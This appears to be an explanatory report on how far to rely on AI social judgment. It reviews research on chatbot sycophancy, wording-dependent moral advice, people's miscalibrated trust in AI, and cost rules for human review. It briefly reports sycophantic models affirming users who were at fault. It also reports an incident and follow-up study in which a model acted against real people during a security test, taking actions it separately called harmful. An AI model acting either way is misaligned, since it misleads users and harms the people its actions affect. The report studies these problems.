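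More willingness to apologise is not always better, either. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some of them may have owed no apology. The third experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can change how people see a dispute, but not how often the change was for the worse. The first two experiments give better evidence on that point because independent readers had judged the conduct wrong. All three measured intentions after a single exchange, and a commentary from Science Media Centre Spain calls for tests with more varied people and uses.

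Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. They also trusted the approving adviser more and were more willing to use it again. This gives developers a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy, and it casts doubt on ratings as a measure of how good advice is. The people who rated Appiah's and GPT-4o's answers were judging advice to strangers, so they had less reason to enjoy flattery, but their ratings still measured how much they approved of the advice.

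### Advice that depends on the wording

A good adviser's answer should depend on the situation rather than on how someone phrases the question. Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on this in four experiments, which PsyPost describes. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

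We can't tell these two tendencies apart by asking a single question. Suppose a woman discovers that a colleague has been claiming false expenses, and she asks a model what to do.

| Model's tendency | "Should I report him?" | "Should I keep quiet about it?" | Resulting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers inaction | No | Yes | Keep quiet both times |
| Prefers to answer "no" | No | No | Keep quiet, then report him |

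Someone who asked only the first question would get the same advice from both models. Asking both shows that the second model's answer depends little on the colleague. The first model is at least consistent, and its advice may sometimes be right, but keeping quiet can do as much harm as speaking up.

These tendencies could add to the effect of sycophancy. Someone who asks "Should I apologise?" after a quarrel often hopes that the answer is no. Flattery, a preference for inaction and a tendency to answer "no" would each make a model more likely to say no, even when the person should apologise.

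Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models made different moral choices when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", a change that carries no meaning. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences are unreliable because the way researchers presented the options distorted the answers. This problem affects results that make models look good as well as those that make them look bad.

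Researchers sometimes have to press a model to answer. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies. When a model replied that an AI has no moral preferences, they told it to pick an option. This let them compare the model with people, but the resulting score is based on a choice the model would not have offered an ordinary user.

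Judgments can also change when a developer updates a model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the total benefit and less to individual rights. A deployer would therefore have to check each new version.

### Whose social norms?

High scores on these tests show agreement with Western experts. Researchers in Australia and Switzerland developed the emotional intelligence tests, and Mittelstädt and colleagues warn that the answer key in their own study also reflects Western standards. Cheng and colleagues compared models with English-speaking Reddit users and American columnists, and recruited only people in the US for their experiments.

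This matters most for questions about how to treat people. Suppose a junior employee notices a mistake in a manager's presentation. In one workplace, pointing it out in the meeting shows commitment. In another, it humiliates the manager, and the employee should raise it privately. A model that has learned the first workplace's norm could score very well on a test written there and give harmful advice in the second.

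Testing a model in several languages only partly solves the problem. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compares models in English, Hebrew and Russian, but it concerns systematic errors in reasoning rather than social judgment. Translating a situational judgment test would not be enough either, because the answer key would still come from the original experts. People who know the local norms would have to judge the options again.

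### Support for people in distress

Nearly a third of American teenagers say they have had "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite. Some users will be in serious distress, and a model that has learned to please them may affirm a belief that is making them worse. Cheng and colleagues refer to well-known incidents in which people have linked sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide. These cases are reason enough to pay attention to the risk, though they can't show how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot.

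Suppose a patient writes to a clinic that his neighbours are sending him signals through the television, and that he now sleeps in his car to get away from them. A model could correctly infer that he is frightened, which is the kind of inference that emotional intelligence tests reward, and then reply that moving to the car was a sensible way to protect himself. The reply would be kind and fit his account, but it would also support what may be a delusion. A model's average performance on everyday disputes gives little information about how it would handle cases like this one.

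Mittelstädt and colleagues are more hopeful. They think models' social skills could help widen access to mental health services, for example by collecting information from patients in conversation, but they note that many researchers have reservations about replacing those services completely. Moore and colleagues say in the title of their 2025 paper, which Cheng and colleagues cite, that language models can't safely replace mental health providers because they express stigma and respond inappropriately. These positions are compatible, because a model could ask patients useful questions and leave someone else to interpret the answers.

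### Choosing an answer and acting on it

People's scores on situational judgment tests help predict helpful and empathetic behaviour, but Mittelstädt and colleagues say it is unclear whether this holds for chatbots. A model may know the approved answer but fail to apply it, just as some models failed to apply what they knew about SimpleToM's characters.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reported a more serious gap after a model acted against real people during a security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats of the test, the model often took an action that it called harmful when asked about it separately. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

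## How do people decide where an AI can be trusted?

People tend to judge an AI as they would judge another person. They expect an AI that answers a hard question well to manage easier ones, and they lose faith in the rest of its work if it makes a mistake that no sensible person would make. Both inferences can be wrong when a system's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Fluent answers make errors harder to notice, and social advice often has no correct answer to check it against. Recent experiments suggest that people can learn when to trust a model if someone tells them whether it was right.

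### Guessing one ability from another

Someone whose friend is always correcting other people's grammar will probably expect that friend to write good sentences too. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* uses this example to introduce *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), in which Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how people make such inferences about AI. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks.

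For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when they would. It predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect people's view of an AI's ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change it.

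Some of the resulting expectations were badly mistaken. People who saw a model correctly answer a question about what Hume thought morality was based on became more confident that it could also recognise an obvious wrong. The second question asked who had done wrong, someone who had stuck a knife in a man's heart or a parent who had taken away a son's games for skipping school. Llama-2 70B answered the Hume question correctly but got this one wrong.

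A more capable model can therefore be wrong more often in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user may sensibly give the weaker model only arithmetic, which it always gets right, but assume that the stronger one can do single-variable calculus too. If the user then gives the stronger model all three kinds of question equally often, it gets a third of them wrong.

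Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing people's expectations with eight models' answers. Let b be BERT's estimate of the probability people would give a model of answering a question correctly. The score for that question is b if the model is right and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong, where α is the extra weight on mistakes. Someone who weighs mistakes this way should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table gives average scores for five of the models, scaled between 0 and 1.

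| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

People's expectations fit GPT-4 best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the differences in the last column are tiny. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and it implies that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%. These beliefs were also simulated rather than collected from people who had used either model. The ranking matters less than the fact that people would have leaned towards trusting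 both models on questions the models got wrong.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. This expectation has some basis, since scores on different benchmarks do tend to rise together. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted a series of choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

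### One strange mistake

People tend to assume that what is hard for a person is hard for an AI, a habit Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call *human projection* in *Human Learning about AI*. They tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and a sample of adults solved 67%, but the problems that most people got wrong were not reliably harder for ChatGPT.

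In one experiment, 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. When people failed a problem 10 percentage points more often, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They seem to have suspected that human difficulty was a weaker guide to ChatGPT's performance, but not how much weaker. After seeing ChatGPT fail, they also lowered their expectations of it more if the problem was easy.

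Dreyfuss and Raux then studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to a ready-made answer. It sometimes chose the answer to a different question. For example, when a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, one wrong answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and another recommended baby food. Neither answer helped, but a person might conceivably have misunderstood the question and given the first one.

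The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. The useless answers were more understandable mistakes for 451 of the parents and stranger ones for the other 454. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes, and trust fell 75% further. When the parents could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49% chose Dewey after the understandable mistakes and 39% after the strange ones. Within three weeks, only about 15 parents in the first group (3.3%) and 6 in the second (1.3%) had used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the choice of link is better evidence.

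Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some parents turned away from a good system because of how its mistakes looked. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this irrational. It is natural for someone who knows little about how a chatbot works to start by considering what its mistakes would mean if a person had made them.

Projection can also make people rely on AI too much. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

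Half of the 117 participants dealt with an AI that had a name, typed out its answers and was described in the instructions as something that acts. The others dealt with a "black box". With the human-like AI, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% with the black box.

The mistake lowered scores only slightly. Giving the AI all 20 problems would yield 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for giving everything to people. The mistake was also hard to avoid. A participant who tried people and the AI 15 times each on the easy problems would see the AI do at least as well as people about 30% of the time by luck. But luck can't explain why the human-like version led to more of these mistakes.

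### The consultant experiment

Professionals can also misjudge where an AI is competent. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave the jagged frontier its name, describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After a first exercise without AI, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of the consultants did tasks that suited GPT-4. The rest worked on a problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

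The 18 tasks that suited GPT-4 were steps in launching a new shoe, such as finding ideas for a neglected market, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. Scores rose by 43% for consultants who had done worse on the first exercise and by 17% for those who had done better.

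The other problem was to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. The consultants had notes from staff interviews and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting.

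Using GPT-4 lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, so more than a fifth of the consultants who would have found the answer alone missed it with the model's help. An introduction to prompting didn't protect them. Accuracy was 60% among consultants who received the introduction and 70% among those who used GPT-4 without it. The introduction may have made them rely on GPT-4 more, but with only about 120 people in each group, the difference could be chance.

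GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might solve the brand problem easily. The researchers also used only one problem of this kind, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. The consultants' behaviour is the more lasting finding. They had all the evidence for a problem in their own field that most of their colleagues solved unaided, and many still accepted a wrong answer. Graders also rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, even when those were wrong.

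### Convincing wrong answers

Good writing can raise people's confidence in an answer without making it more likely to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each person read 40 answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The multiple-choice questions were hard enough that most participants could not check the answers from their own knowledge.

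The researchers measured how often people were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached 59% to 60%. On the same measure, the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, reached 75% to 78%. The explanations therefore left out much of the available information about the models' reliability.

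In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations but kept the answers the same. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

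Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth, although their own answers were no more accurate. How useful these phrases are depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are, and a model can give high probabilities to wrong answers, as Jev often did on SimpleToM.

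In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a range of questions easy enough that people could rely on a model's answers. They tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging an agenda. The models made more mistakes on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty was a better guide here than in Dreyfuss and Raux's maths problems. But the models also failed at some very easy questions, and GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was mostly on medium and hard ones.

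Newer models also gave fewer non-answers. Early models often produced something that nobody could mistake for a reply, while GPT-4 almost always replied, even when it was wrong. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could see were difficult. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were close to safe, because their answers are simple to check.

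These models date from 2023 or earlier, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length, so mistakes on easy questions are probably much rarer now. The findings about the checkers' mistakes are less likely to be out of date.

### Trusting social advice

Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, but social advice is much harder to check. Suppose a manager asks a model why a talkative employee has gone quiet in meetings, and it replies that she probably feels overlooked. The manager starts praising her work more, but she stays quiet. The model may have been wrong, and she may be quiet because she has a sick child and is short of sleep. Or the model may have been right, and the praise came too late. The manager can't tell which unless the employee explains.

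The reply's tact may make it more convincing. A colleague who writes sensitively about other people's feelings has usually paid attention to them, so sensitive language is reasonable evidence of understanding in a person, but weaker evidence in a model. According to *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), human-like behaviour such as showing empathy can make a conversation feel more natural and personal, and may come from a model's training data or from deliberate design. Neither origin guarantees that the model has understood the employee.

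There is less direct evidence that warmth makes people follow bad social advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval of people's conduct influenced them, but a friendlier tone made no reliable difference. Hearing what they hoped to hear may influence people more than a kind manner does. The manager might accept being told he was right more readily than a tactful suggestion that he was the problem.

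People can also trust AI too little in social matters. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) describes a survey experiment with 1,491 people in the US that compared the effects of news about AI with those of news about other advances. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* reports that people trusted advances involving AI much less than other advances in the same field. The gap was widest for dating and relationships and narrowest for medicine. However, these are attitudes to news of progress, and people may respond differently to a particular piece of advice.

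In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. Likewise, the manager may believe that no machine understands people and still act on what the model wrote about his employee.

### Learning where a model fails

Practice improves people's judgment when they find out whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's stated confidence and then learned whether its answer was correct. The stated confidence was more accurate in some versions of the AI than in others. Within 50 rounds, participants became substantially better at interpreting it, which suggests that people can learn to correct for an AI whose stated confidence is too high. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found a similar but gradual improvement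 among people who had to decide when a machine translation was bad enough to request another.

Outside the laboratory, such feedback is often late or missing. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance to the assistant's accuracy after only a few conversations. The researchers expected this to be harder without the answers. They note that people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know, and that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear.

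Instead of waiting for people to learn from experience, an organisation could teach them where a model fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that this helped users anticipate a model's errors but did not improve the combined accuracy of user and model. Users who know that an answer may be wrong don't necessarily know the right one. Warnings may still have a narrower benefit. In three experiments set in a medical context, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warning people about AI errors made them less likely to adopt an AI's biases themselves.

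Learning how far to trust a system overall is also easier than learning its separate strengths and weaknesses. The participants in *Learning to Trust* had one signal to interpret. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, people had to learn about several abilities, and their understanding remained incomplete, particularly of what the AI was good and bad at. People who rely on an AI's social judgment also have to learn its separate strengths and weaknesses, but with much less feedback. A manager who consults a model about one difficult employee a month would need more than four years to see 50 cases, would rarely learn whose judgment had been right, and would be using a different model by the end.

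## What does an average score say about a single case?

An average score shows how well an AI did on the mix of cases in a test. It is a poor guide to any one case, and it can also mislead a deployer about overall accuracy if the deployer's cases differ from the test's. An economic model explains why users may run into a system's weak spots more often than they expect. To decide which cases to leave to the AI, a deployer needs to know how accurate it is on each kind of case, how serious an error would be, and the resources needed for a person to check.

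### Gaps between known answers

The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, which varies randomly but without jumps along the line. The AI knows the answers at scattered points. Between two neighbouring points, its best possible estimate is a straight line from one known answer to the other.

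The estimate becomes less reliable towards the middle of a gap. For a task at distance s from one end of a gap of length X,

expected squared error = s × (X − s) / X

This is zero at both ends and X/4 in the middle, and it averages X/6 over the whole gap.

Gans compares the system to a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Suppose its spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can accept an average of up to 6 metres would cross based on the engineer's figure, but shouldn't, because 6.8 metres is over their limit.

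The more uneven the gaps, the larger this effect. The average gap that a random task falls into is the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, and 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the known points lie completely at random with density λ, CV is 1. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the average gap a task falls into is 2/λ. Dividing by 6 gives the expected error on a random task:

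expected squared error = 1 / (3λ)

Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. Gans assigns a value of 1 to a perfect answer and 0 to not using the AI. An error lowers an answer's value by the squared error divided by q, so a small q means high stakes, because even a small error then lowers the value a lot. Users who can't tell reliable answers from unreliable ones have to use the AI for everything or for nothing. Using it for everything is worthwhile when q is at least 1/(3λ).

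### Closing the gaps and finding them

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Expected squared errors halve on average, but 80% of the bridge still consists of long spans, and these are still four times as long as the short ones. In the same way, a model with more knowledge can be better everywhere and just as uneven relative to its own average. (The jaggedness index is different because it compares a model with people.)

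This follows from assuming that new knowledge is scattered in the same way as the old. A developer could instead look for the longest gaps. Adding a pylon in the middle of every 8-metre span would reduce the average error from 1.13 to 0.60, while adding one to every 2-metre span would reduce it only to 1.10. However, Gans points out that both improvements would earn the same score on a benchmark that weights every gap equally, so developers would have little reason to look for the worst gaps.

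Users can also benefit from finding out where the gaps are, even if the AI stays the same. The table applies Gans's formulas to the bridge for a user with q = 1.

| What the user can see | When the user relies on the AI | Average payoff, gaps of 2 and 8 | Average payoff, gaps of 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Which gap a task is in | When the gap's average payoff is positive | 0.13 | 0.43 |
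| The expected error on each task | When it is no more than 1 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

With the original gaps, using the AI for everything does more harm than good, but the AI is useful to someone who can avoid the long gaps. With the shorter gaps, this user has no reason to avoid any task, so the extra information has no value. It would still be valuable at higher stakes. For a user with q = 0.5, the shorter gaps give payoffs of −0.13, 0.13 and 0.24, the same as the first user got with the original gaps.

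Information about the gaps is most valuable when using the AI for every task would just break even. In that case, if the known points lie at random, a user who could see the expected error on each task would rely on the AI for about 60% of tasks and get an average payoff of about 0.34.

Avoiding tasks that an AI does unreliably has a drawback, which Gans calls an abstention trap. If a clinic stops using its AI for teenagers' messages because the AI misses too many signs of distress, the clinic won't notice when a later version handles them well unless it tests that version on such messages.

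### Where social judgment doesn't fit the model

Gans offers the model as a simple way to think about reliability, not as a description of how language models work. Several of its assumptions may not hold for social judgment.

One assumption behind applying an average score to a single case is that similar tasks have similar answers. In Ullman's altered false-belief stories, making a bag transparent changed little of the text but reversed what the character Sam should believe. A case can therefore look very similar to one that the AI handles well and still need a different answer.

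In the model, errors are also equally likely in either direction. Social sycophancy skews them in the user's favour, possibly even in the most familiar kinds of quarrel, and more knowledge of similar cases would not necessarily remove that bias. Updates can also make some abilities worse. GPT-5, for example, did worse than o1-preview on part of SimpleToM, whereas Gans's analysis of what users learn from experience assumes that each update improves every ability.

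Placing all tasks on a single line is less of a problem. Gans shows that users still run into large gaps disproportionately often when tasks differ in many ways, although the exact factor of two may not hold.

The assumption that every task has one correct answer is harder to fix. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who judged the behaviour acceptable with how often a model did when asked repeatedly. The two rates were close when nearly everyone agreed, but for the GPT models they differed by about 34 percentage points when people were almost evenly divided.

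Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would differ by no more than 10 points from a group in which at least 90% agreed, but by 50 points from an evenly divided group. The result therefore shows that models tend to give one answer where people give several, not that they reach worse verdicts on divisive cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) likewise found that models often give a single recommendation where people persistently disagree. Their confidence may not reflect the disagreement either. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), several leading models were overconfident even when their moral preferences differed from the human consensus.

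To measure accuracy on such cases, a deployer first has to decide what counts as an error. A clinic might count a reply as wrong if most of its experienced staff would have responded differently. When the staff disagree, the clinic would need another standard, such as whether the reply asked the patient for the missing information.

### The mix of cases

In Gans's bridge example, users fare worse than the average score suggests, but this depends on their tasks being spread evenly along the line. If a clinic's patients mostly write about things the AI handles well, it will do better there than its test score suggests. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), another version of the paper, states the condition more generally: an organisation loses more than a benchmark suggests exactly when it uses the system most for the tasks the system handles worst.

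Test designers often make this more likely by removing ambiguous items, as Gu and colleagues did for SimpleToM. That makes the answer key more trustworthy, but real patients still send confusing messages. Russo and colleagues also suspect that people most want moral advice on questions where others disagree.

Averaging also creates a problem because a uniform average implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable (Koyejo, 2026). The same model can get a different score if different items are selected. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that removing items to make uneven benchmarks more balanced significantly changed models' overall accuracy.

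Suppose a clinic uses an AI to choose among several responses to each patient's message. The AI chooses correctly for 95% of routine messages, such as a request to move an appointment, but for only 40% of ambiguous ones. An example of an ambiguous message is "Don't bother calling me back", which could come from a patient who feels better or from one who has given up.

| | Routine messages | Ambiguous messages | Overall accuracy |
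|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% |
| Clinic | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5% |

The AI is the same in both rows. It gets each kind of message right either 95% or 40% of the time, so neither overall figure is a good estimate for any one message.

Gans recommends this sort of reweighting, in which an organisation multiplies the score for each kind of task by the share of its work that is of that kind, then adds up the results. It can do this only if the provider publishes a separate score for each kind. The result will be too high if the clinic's ambiguous messages are harder than the test's.

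### The cost of errors and reviews

Suppose the clinic assigns a loss of 100 to each error and 2 to each staff review of a message, in whatever unit it chooses. After review, 92% of decisions are right for each kind of message, so the average loss for a reviewed message is 2 for the review plus 8 for the remaining errors.

| Policy | Cost per routine message | Cost per ambiguous message | Average cost |
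|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5 | 60 | 32.5 |
| Review everything | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Review only ambiguous messages | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Reviewing every message costs less than a third as much as relying on the AI alone. Reviewing only the ambiguous ones costs even less. It saves staff time and avoids errors, since the reviewers are slightly less accurate than the AI on routine messages.

The last policy works only if the clinic can tell which messages are ambiguous. Suppose a share m of them slips past unreviewed. Each of those costs 60 instead of 10, and half of all messages are ambiguous, so the average cost rises by 0.5 × 50 × m:

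average cost = 7.5 + 25m

At m = 10%, the cost is 10, the same as for reviewing everything. If the clinic misses more than one ambiguous message in ten, it would do better to review every message.

Reviewing a routine message is a much cheaper mistake, because it costs 10 instead of 5. If the clinic sends a share f of its routine messages for review, the average cost rises by another 2.5f. Selective review is then worthwhile if 10m + f is less than 1. A clinic that reviewed 40% of its routine messages would still save money if it missed fewer than 6% of the ambiguous ones.

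### When to leave a case to the AI

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let a be the AI's accuracy on a particular kind of case, h the accuracy after review, r the cost of a review and L the cost of an error. Leaving the case to the AI costs (1 − a) × L on average, while reviewing it costs r + (1 − h) × L. The AI alone is cheaper when

a > h − r/L

The clinic's threshold is 0.92 − 2/100, or 90%. The AI scores above it on routine messages and far below it on ambiguous ones.

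Applying the rule to an average score can be expensive. The test score of 89.5% is just below the threshold, so a clinic that relied on it would review every message and pay 10 per message. If 95% of the test items had been routine, the score would have been 92.25%, and the clinic would have reviewed nothing and paid 32.5 per message.

The threshold rises with the stakes, from 72% if an error costs 10 to 91.8% if an error costs 1,000, but it never exceeds h. Even when errors are extremely costly, a review doesn't help if it leaves decisions less accurate than the AI's own. The relevant accuracy is that of people who have seen the AI's answer, which may be lower than their accuracy working alone, as it was for the consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand problem.

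If reviewers never made mistakes, h would be 1 and the threshold would be 1 − r/L. This is a version of Chow's rule from 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out for choices between two answers. Under the rule, a program answers only if the probability of one answer is above 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining to answer as a fraction of the penalty for an error.

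Some errors are much worse than others, and a single threshold for review treats them all alike. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a program that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. In their main scenario, missing a dangerous day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. With perfect reviewers, a "safe" prediction is worth checking if its chance of error is above 1%, but a "dangerous" prediction is worth checking only if its chance of error is above 33%. A clinic might similarly check a prediction of "not in distress" at a much lower chance of error than a prediction of "in distress".

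The cost of review can also change during the day. If a backlog makes patients wait longer and raises the clinic's cost per review from 2 to 12, the threshold falls to 80%. The ambiguous messages would still be worth reviewing until the cost reached 52. In a simulation in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), an error cost at most 2. The policy stopped using experts once an expert review cost 3 or more, although the language model was right only 67.83% of the time.

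DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether eight language models could apply such a threshold themselves. The models had to predict, for example, whether a loan would be approved or a comment labelled toxic, then either act on their prediction or *escalate*, passing the case to a person. They were also told how accurate a prediction in such a case would be. Without information about costs, GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%.

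Some models did better when told how bad an error was compared with an escalation. If an error is four times as bad, a model should escalate when it is less than 75% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time without this information and 87.1% of the time with it and more reasoning. After training on worked calculations, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B almost always made the right choice, but this fell to about 84% of the time when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but a model also needs to know how accurate it is on the case at hand.

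A model's estimates of its own accuracy, like an average test score, can be about right overall but far off for particular kinds of case. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but for some kinds of case they were up to 38 percentage points too low or 27 too high. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using Chow's rule with confidence scores that are only estimates.

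A deployer can instead check the AI's answers on a sample of its own cases. The sample has to be larger when the accuracy is close to the threshold. If the clinic's AI got 95 of 100 routine messages right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, so the clinic couldn't be sure it was above 90%. If it got 4 of 10 ambiguous messages right, the plausible range would be much wider, from about 17% to 69%, but all of it would be well below the threshold.

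## How should a deployer decide how much to rely on AI social judgment?

A deployer can decide how much to rely on an AI's social judgment by testing it on their own cases. The test should cover one well-defined judgment and include the kinds of cases where the AI is probably weakest. It should also measure whether human review improves the AI's answers, because review often helps less than people expect. In experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

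Suppose a company receives 600 written harassment complaints a year and wants an AI assistant to help sort them. About 60 are urgent, meaning an investigator should contact the writer the same day. Investigators now read the complaints in the order they arrive and get to each one within a week.

### Naming the judgment

"Sorting complaints" could mean several different judgments, and mistakes in each would harm different people.

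| Judgment | Mistake in one direction | Mistake in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| How soon should someone read this? | A person in danger waits a week | Investigators hurry to a case that could wait, which delays others |
| Does this describe harassment? | The company ignores misconduct | A colleague faces an investigation over a misunderstanding |
| Is the writer telling the truth? | The company disbelieves a victim | An innocent person comes under suspicion |

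The first judgment is the best one to give to the AI. Investigators read every complaint eventually, so they can correct a mistake about timing, and they usually learn within days whether they should have seen a complaint sooner. But the company may never find out who was telling the truth, and without knowing that, it can't test how well the AI judges it.

Even the first judgment requires social understanding. One employee writes, "My supervisor keeps waiting by my car after the late shift. It's probably nothing." To recognise this as urgent, a reader has to consider what the supervisor may intend and why the employee plays it down.

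### Building a test from real complaints

The company could remove the names from last year's 600 complaints and have three experienced investigators label each one as urgent or ordinary. They should work separately, without seeing the AI's answers or how the company handled the case. The company's past decisions would make a poor answer key because they include its mistakes.

Suppose the investigators all agree on 480 complaints and split two to one on the other 120. Two investigators chosen at random would agree on all of the first group and a third of the second:

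(480 + 120 × 1/3) / 600 = 86.7%

An AI that agreed with a randomly chosen investigator 87% of the time would therefore agree with the investigators about as often as they agree with one another. The highest possible score is 93.3%, which an AI would get by always siding with the majority. The remaining 6.7% isn't error, because qualified people disagree about the right answer on those complaints.

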